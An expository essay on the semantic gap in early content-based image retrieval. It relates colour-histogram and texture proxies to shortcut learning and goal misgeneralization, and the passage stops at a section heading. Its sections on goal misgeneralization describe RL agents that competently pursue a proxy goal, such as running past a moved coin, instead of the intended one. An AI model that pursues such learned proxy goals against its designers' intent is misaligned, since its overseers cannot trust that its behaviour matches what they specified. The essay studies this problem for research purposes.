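# The Semantic Gap in Early Image Retrieval and the Detection of Spurious Proxy Features in Learned Objectives

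## The semantic gap, proxy features and goal misgeneralization defined

Content-based image retrieval searches a picture collection using what a program can compute from the pixels, without captions or keywords. The field grew quickly during the 1990s. Its programs ranked pictures by colour, texture and shape, but users wanted pictures of a particular thing or with a particular meaning. Researchers came to call this mismatch the semantic gap. In many searches the gap did no visible harm. For example, sunsets are often orange, so a program that ranks pictures by how orange they are will find sunsets, and its user may never learn that it used only colour.

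Machine learning has a newer, similar problem. A system trained to pursue one goal can end up pursuing another that matched the first throughout training, and it can keep pursuing the second goal competently after conditions change and the two no longer match. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

### Searching without captions

Before content-based search, people usually searched large picture collections by keyword or simply browsed them, according to Veltkamp and Tanase's *Content-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2000). Keyword search requires an indexer to look at every picture and write down what it shows. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, December 2000), a review of 200 references, reports the common objections to this labelling. Labelling thousands of images is slow, and expensive enough to upset the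 economics of the database. Labels are also seldom complete and depend on context, and a significant fraction of requests concern something that no label captures.

IBM's QBIC (Query By Image Content) was an early attempt at an alternative. Niblack, Barber and colleagues (1993), in *QBIC project*, set out to query images by their content. Two years later, Ashley, Flickner and colleagues (1995), in *The Query By Image Content (QBIC) System*, described a prototype with a test database of over 2,300 images. Users could pick red from a colour wheel, choose a texture from a palette or draw a shape. They could also ask, for example, for pictures with a green background and a round red object in the upper left, or start a new search from one of the returned images.

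In query by example, the user supplies an image and the system returns the images it scores as most similar. The system first reduces every picture to a feature vector, a list of numbers describing properties such as colour and texture. In QBIC, this list might hold 64 numbers. These are low-level features, which means the system computes them directly from the pixels. A colour histogram, for instance, records how much of each colour a picture contains. The system treats each vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and returns the pictures whose points are nearest to the query's. According to Smeulders and colleagues, most systems of the time worked like this, and they thought the method well suited to finding another picture of the same object. For other purposes, a single picture often gives too little context to determine which of its many interpretations the user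 has in mind.

Despite their cost, captions could record facts that the pixels lacked. Enser, Sandom and Lewis reproduce a request for "A photo of a 1950s fridge" and the catalogue entry for a picture that meets it. The entry gives the date as circa 1952 and the model as an English Electric 76A. An expert might guess the decade from the styling, but the cataloguer supplied the date. The entry also includes the keywords "female" and "bending", so the photograph could equally meet a request for pictures of housework. If a user submitted the photograph as a query by example, the program would have no way to determine whether the user wanted 1950s fridges or housework.

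### What the semantic gap is a gap between

Smeulders and colleagues define the semantic gap as a "lack of coincidence" between what one can extract from visual data and the interpretation the same data have "for a user in a given situation". They distinguish it from the sensory gap, which is the gap between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it.

The last words of the definition make the semantic gap a relation between a picture, a person and an occasion, so a picture's meaning does not depend on its pixels alone. The review cites a study of journalists who sometimes wanted one specific image, sometimes a picture to go with a broad story, and sometimes a filler chosen only for its looks. For a journalist who needs a filler in warm colours, a program that compares colours may come very close to the right notion of similarity. For a colleague who uses the same program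 and collection to find a portrait of a certain minister, the gap is very large. To find a semantic gap, a tester therefore has to know what the user wanted as well as inspect the program and the images.

The review blames most of the disappointments with early systems on the failure to recognise that the gap existed and to design for it. This is presented as an expert judgement ("We opine"). It could hardly have rested on measured failure rates, since the same review found that fair comparisons of methods under similar circumstances were virtually absent. Other problems plainly contributed too. No general method could divide an arbitrary photograph into its objects, and attaching a full set of meanings to images would have required, at the least, recognising any object from a single picture, which nobody could yet do. Still, a team that knows its features are crude can plan around them,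 for instance by letting the user correct the results, which it would have no reason to do if it took similar colours for similar meaning.

### Scoring a ranked list

To compare systems, researchers need a test collection: a fixed set of images, a set of queries, and human judgements of which images are relevant to each query. Two simple measures came over from text search. If A is the set of images that the system returns and R the set of relevant ones, then

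precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|  and  recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|.

Precision is the fraction of the returned images that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of the relevant images that the system returned. Neither measures order, which matters because a search engine returns a ranked list and its user starts at the top. Average precision takes order into account. It is calculated by computing the precision of the list down to each relevant image, then averaging the results over all the relevant images.

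Suppose two images are relevant to a query and the system ranks them 1st and 3rd. At rank 1, the only image so far is relevant, so precision is 1/1. At rank 3, two of the three images are relevant, so precision is 2/3. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A relevant image that the system never retrieves counts as zero, so if the second one had not been retrieved, the score would have been (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these scores over all queries. If a second query scored 0.25, the system's MAP would be (0.83 + 0.25)/2 = 0.54.

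MAP gives every query equal weight, however many relevant items it has, and the average can hide wide variation. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook section published by Cambridge University Press in 2008, gives 0.1 to 0.7 as a normal range for a single system's scores on different queries. Scores usually vary less between systems on the same query than between queries on the same system, so a score reflects the choice of queries as well as the quality of the system. Smeulders and colleagues point out that people's judgements of relevance are fairly stable for text documents but much less so for images, because an image without accompanying words can be interpreted in more ways. MAP scores for image retrieval therefore also depend on who judges relevance and in what situation.

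The same review gives an example of how much queries can differ in difficulty. A search for a sunset may only require finding a large orange disc near the centre of the image. Searching for a lamp sounds no harder to most people, but lamp designs vary so much that no similar shortcut exists. A system with good colour features could therefore score very well on the sunset and badly on the lamp. Average precision doesn't depend on why an image ranked high, so a program that responds to the orange colour can get the same score as one that responds to the sun.

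### Proxies, correlations and learned objectives

The orange disc is a proxy feature, which is a feature that a system relies on in place of the intended one because the two usually occur together. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the available data but fails when conditions change. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but a spurious correlation is a property of the data and can exist without any system relying on it. For example, a collection in which every sunset is orange and nothing else is orange contains a spurious correlation even if no program uses it. Finding out whether a program does use it requires a distinguishing case, which is a test case where the correct output differs from the one the proxy would give, such as a grey sunset or an orange on a plate.

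QBIC's engineers decided what the program would measure, but in a modern system, training determines most of this. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a large body of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system is an agent that acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Training favours whatever earns reward in the training conditions, but the agent may pursue something else in other conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward that the designers set, from the behavioural objective, which is the one that the agent's conduct appears to optimize. A plainer name for the behavioural objective is the learned objective. In the paper's best-known experiment, an agent trained on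 video-game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

An agent can fail to do what its designer wants in two different ways. One is goal misspecification, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as a failure where the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intends. The other is goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the specification is correct. The coin experiment is an example, since the agent had earned reward only for reaching the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasize this difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* because earlier work on unintended goals had mostly looked for the fault in the reward.

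Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization has three parts. In the new conditions, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. Their provisional criterion for having a capability is, roughly, that a little tuning would be enough to make the system do the task well. A system can have a goal in this sense without desiring anything or representing an aim internally, as long as an observer can view its behaviour as performing some task well.

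Langosco and colleagues express a similar idea in terms of probability. One can try to explain the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces in the new environment, τ, as the behaviour of something that pursues a reward or of a device that follows a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and, on average, τ is more probable under the first explanation than under the second (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). An agent that died or got stuck in the altered levels would have shown a capability failure instead.

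*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why correct feedback does not prevent this. It calls a training environment ambiguous between an objective U and another objective Ũ if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both under all the conditions that training covers. Suppose also that somewhere outside those conditions, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. The paper proves that a training method which may return any agent that is fully capable in training may then return one that pursues Ũ there. Correct feedback cannot rule this out because no case in the training data distinguishes the two objectives.

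The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them often to favour the proxy, which may use simpler features than the intended objective or give the agent a target more often. They argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on these biases, because the other conditions (training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that later diverges from the goal) are easy to meet.

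The distinction between a failure of goal and a failure of capability matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of its surroundings. A better model would probably reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the agent judges outcomes by the wrong standard, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong outcomes. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability as well, and holds that nobody can yet show conclusively that the examples of goal misgeneralization involve systems learning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not in deployment. The distinction is even harder to make for a system that only sorts or ranks pictures.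 Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to image classifiers that use unreliable features, since both work well in familiar conditions and fail outside them, but they find capability and goal difficult to separate in the classifiers.

### The question, and the obvious objection

Retrieval researchers found several ways to show that a system was matching pictures by grass, picture frames or the tone of a scanner when users wanted them matched by subject. They also classified these failures. Which of these methods and categories help to detect goal misgeneralization?

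One objection to the comparison is that engineers chose the features of early retrieval systems, whereas modern proxies are learned. Smeulders and colleagues note that searching for a category differs from older work on object recognition partly because it has no explicit training phase for selecting features. Anyone could look up whether QBIC used colour. By the definitions above, a colour-matching program that returns an orange on a plate to someone who wanted a sunset is a case of misspecification, because the program correctly computes a similarity measure that poorly represents what the user wanted. It is not a case of goal misgeneralization, because the program learned nothing.

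The objection seems right about causes, but it has less force against the methods of detection. Many of them involve changing a picture and checking how the ranking changes, which works the same way whether a person or a training process picked the feature. The engineers also knew less than the objection implies. They knew that their program compared colours, but they could not tell from its design whether the colours that decided a ranking in a given collection came from the tiger or from the grass behind it. The difference between hand-picked and learned features was also shrinking by 2000. Some systems already adjusted the weights of their features to the results that a user marked as relevant, and Smeulders and colleagues concluded that to bring meaning to the user "learning is inevitable".

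Even granting the objection, a tester who suspected an early retrieval system of relying on a proxy had a short list of candidates, because the designers had written down everything the program measured. A learned objective comes with no such list, so the tester has to guess what the proxy might be before building a case that would expose it.

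## How colour and texture come to stand in for meaning

An early retrieval system measured only a few things because it worked in a few fixed steps. It sorted a picture's colours into bins and counted them, measured the texture, compared both with the query, weighted the differences and ranked the collection. None of these steps referred to horses or sunsets, but together they often produced rankings that looked as if the system had recognised them.

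### From pixels to a ranked list

Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, developed the colour step for robots that had to recognise objects in real time. A camera gives each pixel a red, a green and a blue value (r, g and b), which they converted to three other axes:

rg = r − g,  by = 2b − r − g,  wb = r + g + b.

The first axis runs from green to red, the second from yellow to blue and the third from dark to light. The first two have 16 sections each and the third has only 8, because brightness varies more with shadows and distance from the light. This gives 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 bins, of which only about 200 received an appreciable number of pixels. This sorting, called quantisation, treats all the colours in one bin as the same, and it separates nearly identical colours if they fall on either side of a boundary. The histogram is the number of pixels in each bin.

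A histogram does not record where the pixels were, so it stays the same when an object moves across the picture or turns upside down. It changes only gradually when the camera moves or something covers part of the object. A change of lighting does alter it, and Swain and Ballard concluded that their method would need a separate correction for that. Because the histogram ignores position, a brown horse in a field also gives the same result as an equal number of brown pixels scattered through the grass.

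A lawn and a green wall can also share a histogram, so systems measured texture separately. Manjunath and Ma (1996), in *Texture Features for Browsing and Retrieval of Image Data*, did this with Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. The program slides it across the picture and calculates, at each position, how strongly the pixels underneath match the stripes. Narrow upright stripes give a strong response on blades of grass, for example, and wide horizontal ones on a ploughed field seen from the side. With four stripe widths and six orientations there are 24 filters. For each filter, the program keeps the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the response strength, so 48 numbers describe the texture. The distance between two textures i and j is a sum over all the filters:

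d(i, j) = Σ ( |μ(i) − μ(j)| / α(μ) + |σ(i) − σ(j)| / α(σ) ).

Here α is the number's standard deviation across the database. Dividing by it keeps a filter with large values from dominating the sum.

To test these features, Manjunath and Ma cut 116 photographs of textures into 16 tiles each, used the tiles as queries, and counted how many of the other 15 tiles from the same photograph appeared among the top 15 results. On average, 74% did. For a photograph of clouds, 25% did, and some of the wrong tiles in the difficult cases looked quite similar to the query. The test measured how well the 48 numbers capture texture, but not whether texture indicates a subject. Smeulders and colleagues thought that most texture measures "offer little semantic referent", which made them a poor fit for users who wanted to describe a picture in words.

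To compare colours, Swain and Ballard introduced histogram intersection. For a query histogram Q and a database picture's histogram D, the program takes the smaller of the two values in each bin and adds these up:

Q ∩ D = Σ min(Qⱼ, Dⱼ).

Swain and Ballard compared camera images with stored histograms of known objects. For each bin, they took the smaller of the two histograms' counts, then added these up and divided the sum by the number of pixels in the stored histogram to get a score between 0 and 1. If the bins hold fractions instead of counts, and each histogram's fractions add up to 1, the division changes nothing. The score then equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the bins, so it ranks pictures in the same order as that simpler distance.

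The last step combines the measurements. In the usual procedure, described in *Features for Image Retrieval* (Deselaers, Keysers and Ney, 2007), the program scales the distances for colour, texture and other properties to the same range, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and sorts the collection by the total. A designer or user can adjust the weights, but only for properties that the program measures. Someone looking for horses can give colour more weight and texture less, but can't give weight to whether an image shows a horse, because the program doesn't measure that.

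### A horse, a meadow and a beach

Suppose a user looking for horses submits a photograph of a horse on grass, and the program sorts colours into only three bins.

| Picture | Green | Brown | Blue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: horse on grass | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Empty meadow | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Horse on a beach | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The meadow scores 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.85, and the horse on the beach scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.35, so the program ranks a picture with no horse far above a picture with one. Grass contributes 0.70 of the meadow's score. Brown can add at most 0.20 to any picture's score, because the horse fills only a fifth of the query. Histogram intersection weights each part of the query by its area, and in most photographs of animals the background covers more area than the animal. Adding texture would not help here, since grass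 dominates the texture of both the query and the meadow.

Swain and Ballard, by contrast, stored a histogram of the object alone and chose their formula so that background pixels in the other picture would not lower the score. If the user could cut the horse out of the query, its 0.20 of brown could serve as the stored histogram, and the program would divide by 0.20. The horse on the beach would then score 0.20/0.20 = 1 and the meadow 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which reverses the ranking. However, early systems could not reliably isolate the horse, so the grass stayed in the query. Even the reversed ranking uses brown as a proxy for the horse, because an empty beach with enough brown sand would also score 1.

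The robot's task was also different, because it had to recognise particular objects already on file. In a test with 66 such objects, the correct one ranked first for 29 of 32 pictures and second for the other three. Swain and Ballard accepted that colour might not be "intrinsically related" to an object's class. In their example, coffee cups in general are not red and white, but if yours is, its colours are very useful for finding it. Retrieval systems applied the same kind of measurement to searches for any horse or any sunset, where colour identifies the subject only if the two happen to be correlated.

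### Why the results often looked right

Colour and layout often carry information about a picture's subject, though how much depends on the collection. Swain and Ballard mention the pigments of living things, the colours that species use to entice or warn, and the colours of packaging and road signs. Smeulders and colleagues add that shades of blue in the upper part of a picture help to identify outdoor scenes, and that photographers usually keep the main subject near the centre.

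Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures includes 50 of horses, 45 of them on grass, and only 5 other green pictures. A program that returns the 50 green pictures has a precision of 45/50 = 0.90, and its user might reasonably conclude that it recognises horses. Adding 450 pictures of empty meadows and golf courses would lower the same program's precision to 45/500 = 0.09 if it returned all 500 green pictures. More generally, Smeulders and colleagues write that a histogram works as long as the colour pattern is unique within the data set, and they cite experiments in which a histogram with 64 bins could tell apart at most about 25,000 images.

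A test reported in 1996 of VisualSEEk, an image search system at Columbia University, shows the problem in real photographs. Its developers inspected 3,100 colour images and found 83 sunsets, which they defined as pictures with a glowing horizon and the sun still partly visible. They then searched by colour in two ways. One search used histograms, with a typical sunset as the query, and the other used colour sets, which record only which colours are prominent in a region. The histograms did much better at the top of the ranking, where the colour sets also returned many yellow and orange flowers. But the histogram search had to return nearly all the images to find all 83 sunsets, while the colour-set search needed to return only 415.

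The flowers had the colours of a sunset, whereas the sunsets at the bottom of the histogram ranking lacked the typical sunset's colour distribution. A user who looked only at the first page of histogram results would have seen neither the flowers nor these sunsets. At full recall, the precision of the colour sets was 83/415 = 0.20, and that of the histograms was about 83/3,100 = 0.03, which is the proportion of sunsets in the collection.

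The same team also searched for pictures with a significant purple region. In that search, colour was what the user wanted rather than a proxy for it, and the colour sets found all 97 relevant pictures with a precision of 0.625. The difference between 0.625 and 0.20 gives only a rough idea of how much precision the method lost when colour was a proxy, because the two queries may also differ in other ways, such as how many irrelevant pictures contain purple or orange.

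### From chosen measures to learned links

A designer who writes a similarity function decides in advance that pictures with similar colours should count as similar. Alternatively, a program can learn what the features indicate. Smeulders and colleagues describe this as estimating P(z | F), the probability of an interpretation z given the features F. One interpretation has probability 1 if F fully determines it, while P(z | F) equals P(z), the probability without looking at the picture, if F is uninformative. Most features "skew" the interpretation without determining it. One early system of this type was MAVIS2, whose developers trained software agents to link image features, through several layers, to concepts expressed as text labels.

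Later annotation models learned such links from large sets of captioned photographs, often from the Corel stock collection, and used them to attach words to new pictures. A model trained this way can learn a proxy that nobody chose. In the first version of the imaginary collection above, 45 of the 50 green pictures show a horse, so a model trained on it will estimate P(horse | green) as 0.90. That estimate is correct for the collection but becomes wrong when someone adds the meadows, and the model's developers could not have foreseen the error from the original data.

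Annotation models of this type still used colour and texture measurements that engineers had designed. In a deep network, training determines the measurements too. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, set out the standard arrangement. An encoder turns the image into a vector, a classifier turns the vector into a score for each class, and training adjusts both to reduce a single number, the loss:

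L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here N is the number of training images, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network gives the correct label yᵢ for image xᵢ. The loss is low when the network gives the correct labels high probability. It does not depend on how the network arrived at those probabilities.

### Two features and one label

Suppose that every training picture labelled "horse" shows grass and no other training picture does. Let c(x) be 1 if picture x contains a horse and 0 otherwise, and let s(x) be 1 if it contains grass and 0 otherwise. Then s(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ) for every training picture. Any rule h that turns the feature into a prediction gives h(s(xᵢ)) = h(c(xᵢ)), so a network that detects grass and one that detects horses make the same predictions on the training data and have the same loss. Held-out pictures from the same source do not distinguish the two networks either, because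 grass and horses coincide there too.

More informative labels might reduce the ambiguity between shortcuts and intended features. Gowda and colleagues point out that an ordinary label identifies the class without describing its attributes or its relations to other classes, so the encoder must infer them from the pixels. The same ambiguity arises outside vision. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that for language models trained to predict text, a shortcut and the intended causal relation are "indistinguishable from observational data alone". Friedl and colleagues' training environments are ambiguous in the same way, but they use rewards instead of labels.

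Researchers call it underspecification when several models perform equally well in training but behave differently in use, and shortcut learning when the resulting model relies on a superficial cue. The loss does not determine which feature a network will use, so other factors must. Candidates include the network's design, its random starting weights, and the way training changes those weights. The evidence indicates that these factors favour some features over others. If they were neutral, networks would learn the intended feature about half the time in cases like the horse and the grass.

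### Which feature the network uses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, so that they could control exactly which properties predicted the label. In one experiment, shape and colour both predicted it perfectly. The researchers then trained a simple linear decoder to recover each property from the network's internal activity. They could recover colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than it had been before training, even though it was a perfect guide to the label. When shape and texture were the two predictors, shape came out ahead. (Networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely more on texture than on shape, so this order is not universal.)

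The order of preference, colour, then shape, then texture, matched how easily the decoder could recover each property from a network with random weights. Some of the preference therefore existed before training began. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work that attributes the bias towards simple functions to the way a network is parameterised, including the properties of its activation functions, rather than to the training algorithm.

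*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another experiment from 2020, by Harshay Shah and four co-authors, in which one feature was much simpler than the other. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Using larger networks, regularisation or combinations of several networks did not change this. However, the 2026 paper treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as the network's most important features, and by this measure networks generally do attend to the photograph. A network may therefore pick up a feature that hardly affects its final predictions.

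The features in both experiments were equally reliable, but networks can also rely on a feature that is less reliable than the alternative. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. One experiment used images of a circle and a square of varying sizes, in which the colour of each shape indicated the label. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This resembles the horse and the meadow, except that histogram intersection favours large areas because its formula adds up pixels, whereas the network acquired a similar bias without being given such a formula.

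They also derived a condition for when this happens in wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Let a be a feature's availability and μ a measure of its predictivity. After some simplifying approximations, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. Under this condition, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It also predicts no such bias in linear networks, which agrees with the experiments.

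Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain more of the mechanism in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They divide a network's output into components, each with its own value λ. In the simplified theory they use, the error in a component after training time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. Suppose one component has λ = 10 and another has λ = 1. When the first has 5% of its error left, the second still has 74%. Cues shared by most of the training images correspond to larger values of λ, so the network learns them sooner.

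Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance between faster and slower features can persist even if training continues. In a special case of their result for linear networks, the final weight on a cue is π/(v + π), where π is the share of training images that have the cue and v is the variation among images that share a cue. If v is 0.25, a cue present in 95% of the images gets a weight of 0.95/1.20 = 0.79, and a cue present in the other 5% gets 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. If v were zero, both would get a weight of 1. In experiments with larger networks, including a ResNet-18, they again found that shortcuts predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more available.

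The linear networks in this analysis are biased, whereas those of Hermann and colleagues are not. The two results are compatible because this analysis concerns the advantage a cue gains from being common in the data, while theirs concerns the advantage of being large or strong in each image.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked how a network learned from handwritten digits printed in colours that correlate with the label. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, and using smaller batches of images for each training step weakened it. The reliance on colour therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the starting bias.

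Their measure of shortcut bias uses pairs of images in which the digits belong to the same class but the colours differ, or the colours match but the digits belong to different classes. A network that relies entirely on colour gets every pair wrong and has a bias of 1, while one that relies entirely on the digit gets every pair right and has a bias of 0. These pairs are distinguishing cases in the sense defined earlier.

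Li and colleagues also prove that some shortcut exists whenever a network has learned a task imperfectly but gets something right. Their definition of a feature, however, covers any property that takes as many values as there are classes, including the network's own pattern of answers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a person could name the shortcut.

Whether more data helps depends on which features compete. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p has a total cost, in bits, of

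L(p) + N × e(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training images and e(p) is the number of extra bits per image that the rule's imperfect predictions require. Suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while a digit rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 900/0.4 = 2,250 images, and after that the digit rule is. Marty and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of coloured digits and recorded when the network's main reliance switched from one feature to another. The observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those that the theory predicted.

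More data can also lead networks to rely on a spurious feature. In a second set-up, the images contained small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only within the training environments. Learning them meant memorising many patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. In the horse and grass example, if both rules predict the training labels equally well, e(p) in the formula is the same for both, so the shorter rule wins however many pictures of the same sort one adds. Only pictures of horses without grass, or grass without horses, would change the result.

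These experiments mostly used artificial images in which researchers had planted a proxy. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, looked for shortcuts in real image sets, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into frequency components. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In these tasks the fine texture identifies the class, yet the networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components. When the researchers trained new networks on images without those components, accuracy rose by up to 10% on images from the same source and by up to 40% on altered ones. Some large pretrained models had the same weakness.

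This finding shows that a proxy can do harm even before conditions change. The networks did worse in familiar conditions because they had learned an easy cue in place of a better one. The result also shows that whether texture is a proxy depends on the task. Texture was misleading in a search for horses, but it is the right thing to measure in a fabric.

There is strong evidence that networks tend to learn easy features over harder ones, but "easy" means something different in almost every one of these works. It can mean recoverable from an untrained network, large in the image, common in the data, simple to describe or low in frequency. These properties often overlap, but no single measure yet covers them all. Researchers can therefore usually explain a shortcut after finding it, but they find it harder to predict which one a network will learn on a new task.

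### Reading off a designed proxy and discovering a learned one

Designed and learned proxies can fail on the same kind of picture. Gowda and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, an image set in which landbirds mostly appear in front of land and waterbirds mostly in front of water. With ordinary training, a network correctly classified 95% of landbirds on land and 77% of waterbirds on water, but only 13% of waterbirds on land. As with the horse on the beach, the system fails when the subject appears without its usual background. Adding information from a language model during training raised accuracy for waterbirds on land to at most 20%.

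An engineer can find the cause of the meadow's score of 0.85 by listing the terms that make it up, which show that green contributed 0.70. Swain and Ballard's histogram backprojection marks where in a picture the colours of a given histogram occur together, so the engineer could also trace the green to the grass. A network's score also comes from arithmetic, but its terms are not labelled "green" or "grass". Decoding the network's internal activity shows which properties one can recover from it, but the experiment with digits and photographs suggests that the predictions can depend on different properties.

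A designed proxy also stays the same until someone rewrites the program. The results on noise, batch size and the amount of data imply that a learned proxy can change whenever someone retrains the network, even if the task and the design stay the same. So a tester who finds that one version relies on the digit cannot assume that the next version will.

One way to discover a learned proxy is to disturb a feature and measure how much accuracy drops. Marty and colleagues did this by shuffling one feature at a time across their test images, for example by giving each digit another image's colour. This works well if the tester already suspects colour and can change it without changing anything else. Şirin and colleagues had to guess less, because they removed every frequency component in turn and recorded the loss of accuracy each time. This identifies the frequencies a network relies on, but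 not what in the picture produces them. To find that out, they rebuilt sample images from the components that had contributed most. In a fabric image, the ordinary network's components showed the background and broad shapes, while those of the network trained without low frequencies showed the fine detail.

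## How retrieval researchers classified the failures

A tester who finds that a program ranks pictures of horses by the grass in them must still identify the type of failure, because different types need different remedies. A better camera won't help if the program ignores the horse, and no program can recover information the camera didn't record. Around 2000, retrieval researchers drew several such distinctions, usually for practical purposes such as choosing features or deciding whether a collection needed captions. Some of their categories closely match present-day failures, but none really corresponds to goal misgeneralization.

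### What the recording leaves out

The sensory gap exists even when everyone agrees about what the user wants. A camera flattens a scene, so two different objects can produce identical images. For example, a life-size cardboard cut-out of a minister, photographed from the front, may look just like the minister. Something in the foreground may also hide the part that distinguishes two objects, and lighting and viewpoint add details specific to the occasion rather than the object. Smeulders and colleagues point out that a program without further knowledge has to treat identical images as possibly showing the same object.

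Distinguishing the two gaps helps a designer decide what knowledge to add. Physics helps with the sensory gap. For instance, an engineer can use the law for how matte surfaces reflect light to design colour features that stay the same when an object turns. But physics can't determine whether the user wanted this minister, any minister or any man in a dark suit. That uncertainty is part of the semantic gap and would remain even if the recording were perfect.

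More information disappears when a program reduces the picture to features. Pavlidis (2008), in *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval*, points out that an image with A pixels and L possible levels per pixel can take L^A forms, while there are fewer than A^L possible histograms. A black-and-white picture of only 100 pixels can take 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, forms. Its histogram records only how many pixels are black, so there are 101 possible histograms, and on average more than 10^28 pictures share each one. Pavlidis also brightened a photograph of a dog and found that, by one set of features, the brightened version was at a distance of 25 from the original and 0 from a different picture.

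Pavlidis treats this loss as part of the semantic gap, which he prefers to call a "semantic abyss". However, the sensory gap could also cover it, because Smeulders and colleagues define that gap in terms of a computational description derived from the recording. The boundary between the two gaps depends on whether the features count as part of the recording.

### Narrow and broad domains

Smeulders and colleagues also graded collections by how much their pictures vary. A narrow domain has "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects of its appearance". Lithographs are an example, because people photograph them under white light, from the front and with nothing in the way. Frontal portraits against a plain background are another. The same faces photographed in a crowd would form a broader domain, since the light, viewpoint and clutter would vary. In a broad domain, appearance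 varies without limit even among pictures with the same meaning. The broadest domain available in 2000 was the set of all images on the Internet.

Researchers meant this classification to help designers choose features and build systems. In a narrow domain, the gap between features and meaning is usually smaller, and designers can build in specialised models, such as one of the geometry of a face. A similar model for a broad domain would need an enormous number of variables, so designers must rely on general principles instead.

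It also explains why a program can look good in one collection and fail in another. Pavlidis compares this to a text search that keeps only the first three letters of each word, so that "app" stands for "apple". The search would work well on articles about food, because they contain few of the words that the abbreviation confuses with "apple", but in a general collection it would also return documents about applications and apparel. For the same reason, green worked as a sign of horses in the imaginary collection described earlier until someone added pictures of meadows.

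### What the searcher is after

The same review sorts searches by aim. In target search, the user wants one specific picture, or another picture of the same object, for example in a catalogue of stamps, art or industrial components. In category search, any picture of a given class will do, such as another variety from a catalogue. In search by association, the user starts with no aim except to find something interesting, and refines the search along the way.

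The user's aim determines what counts as a failure. A different stamp with a similar design is wrong in target search but may be right in category search. In search by association, nobody can mark a result as wrong in advance, because users decide what they want as they go.

Target search is therefore by far the easiest to test. In the 1990s, some designers expected that a system good at finding one specific picture would probably also be good at category search and browsing, in which case testing target search alone would have been enough. Experiments published in 2020, described below, gave reason to doubt this.

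### Levels of query and levels of description

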